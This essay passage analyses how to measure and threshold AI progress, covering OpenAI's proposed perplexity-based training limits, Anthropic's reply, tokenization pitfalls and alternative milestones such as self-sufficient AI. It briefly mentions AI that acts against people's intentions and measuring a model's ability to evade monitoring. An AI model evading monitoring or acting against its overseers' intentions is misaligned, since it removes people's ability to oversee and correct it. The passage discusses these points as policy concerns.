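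The same mistake would lead to large errors in forecasting AI progress. If the best time horizon doubled every 3.6 months over the past year and ended at 27 hours, it rose by about 24 hours. Someone who expects it to rise by the same amount next year will predict 51 hours, while the trend leads to about 270. Levels spaced at constant multiples would help, because people would naturally guess that the next level will take as long as the last, and they would be right as long as the trend held.

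### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a continuous measure to decide when companies should slow down. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, made the case on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Developers take text the model has never seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

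log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*.

Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. At a value of 0.7, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at values between about 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which he proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Although the measure is continuous, a limit divides it into two levels.

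Greg Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

Where the limit is set matters because progress is fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the whole range from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old pace but takes about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on safety tests.

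The acceleration is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) thinks it is probably real, but notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not be adjusted for that change.

Differences in how models divide text into tokens cause a bigger problem when companies compare models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the second divides it into 30 percent more tokens. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.70, the second has 0.54 and would appear to be far past a limit of 0.68. Regulators could fix this by measuring log-perplexity per character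 instead, provided that every company tested on the same text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity makes a poor limit by itself. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the scores he used, which come from Anthropic's own index of general capability:

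| Models compared | Ability to predict text | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 is better | 137 and 149 |

Epoch measured progress of 14 points a year. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is more than a year of progress, but it is barely reflected in perplexity. A limit on perplexity would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

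OpenAI's chart supports him. Mowshowitz observes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that period, METR's time horizon rose from a few minutes to more than two hours by GPT-5. Anyone who followed AI through perplexity would have missed most of the change, as would a reader of DeepMind's table.

Kaplan also objects that, under the limit, companies could easily change their training to worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. He also expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could spend a pause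 in pretraining looking for better ways to train.

These are strong arguments against relying on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan may not disagree much. Kaplan would track perplexity together with capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each extra measure covers something the others miss, but each would need its own limit. Companies would also have to agree on whether to stop a model when it crosses one limit or only when it crosses them all.

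### Combining scores with levels

Since people who act on a score need a cut point anyway, it may be more useful to ask how to publish levels and scores together. Four designs address different complaints about levels:

| Design | False jumps | Hidden progress | Changed criteria | Skewed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with marked bands | reduces them | mostly fixes it, until the test gets too easy | no effect | gives forecasters a number to predict |
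| Cut points fixed in advance, with error margins | removes many that come from noise | no effect | prevents quiet changes | makes forecasts easier to score |
| Dated revisions | no effect | helps if revisions are regular | makes changes visible | shows which criterion a forecast used |
| Specific milestones in place of AGI | avoids them if effects really change there | no effect | helps if the milestone is easy to observe | may still pull forecasts towards the milestone |

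A score with marked bands is the easiest option to produce. METR's chart could carry lines at a working day and a working week, and a journalist could write "41 hours, just past a working week" instead of "level 3". Readers would know that a model that scored 39 hours was almost as good. The bands would probably still influence readers, as the labels on job applicants did even when the scores appeared beside them.

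A company that wants to advertise a level should have to show that the whole error margin lies above the cut point. For a dangerous capability, it is safer to act as soon as any part of the margin reaches the cut point. If measured horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and horizons double every 3.6 months, safeguards would apply about four months before the central estimate crosses the cut point, and the company could advertise the level about four months after. A model with a measured horizon of 41 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 18 to 94 hours, so under a 40-hour cut point it would already need safeguards, but the company couldn't yet advertise the level.

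Scores need dated versions as much as levels do. OpenAI's o3 has 149 points in Kaplan's comparison and 147.06 in Epoch's table. The difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, and someone who took the two figures from different articles might think o3 had improved. Publishers can prevent this by naming the version and re-scoring older systems whenever they change the method. Statisticians do something similar when they publish a price index under both the old and new methods for an overlapping period.

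Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, would replace AGI with more specific milestones. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and, like Geoffrey Irving, thinks the differences between them matter more now that AI is close. For people who use the term to predict that everything will change, she suggests naming the event that would cause the change:

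- fully automated AI research, which could lead to runaway improvement
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- AI that can maintain itself without people, and so could do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

There is a reason to care about each of these, which makes a false threshold less likely. But some are hardly more precise than AGI. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and people could argue for years about whether a system was as adaptable as they are.

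Cotra describes the third milestone in more detail in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died, which would require them to run the power stations, mines and chip factories. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The definition is vivid and hard to weaken, but nobody can run the test. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and it is unclear whether the few people still working are replaceable.

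A milestone on its own is another yes-or-no level, so it doesn't show progress until it is reached. A continuous measure can show progress earlier if it tracks the right thing. Kaplan's proposed measure of how much AI speeds up AI research would do this for Toner's first milestone. If AI made research twice as fast one year and five times as fast the next, officials would know that full automation was getting closer, even if they couldn't tell how hard it would be to replace the last few researchers.
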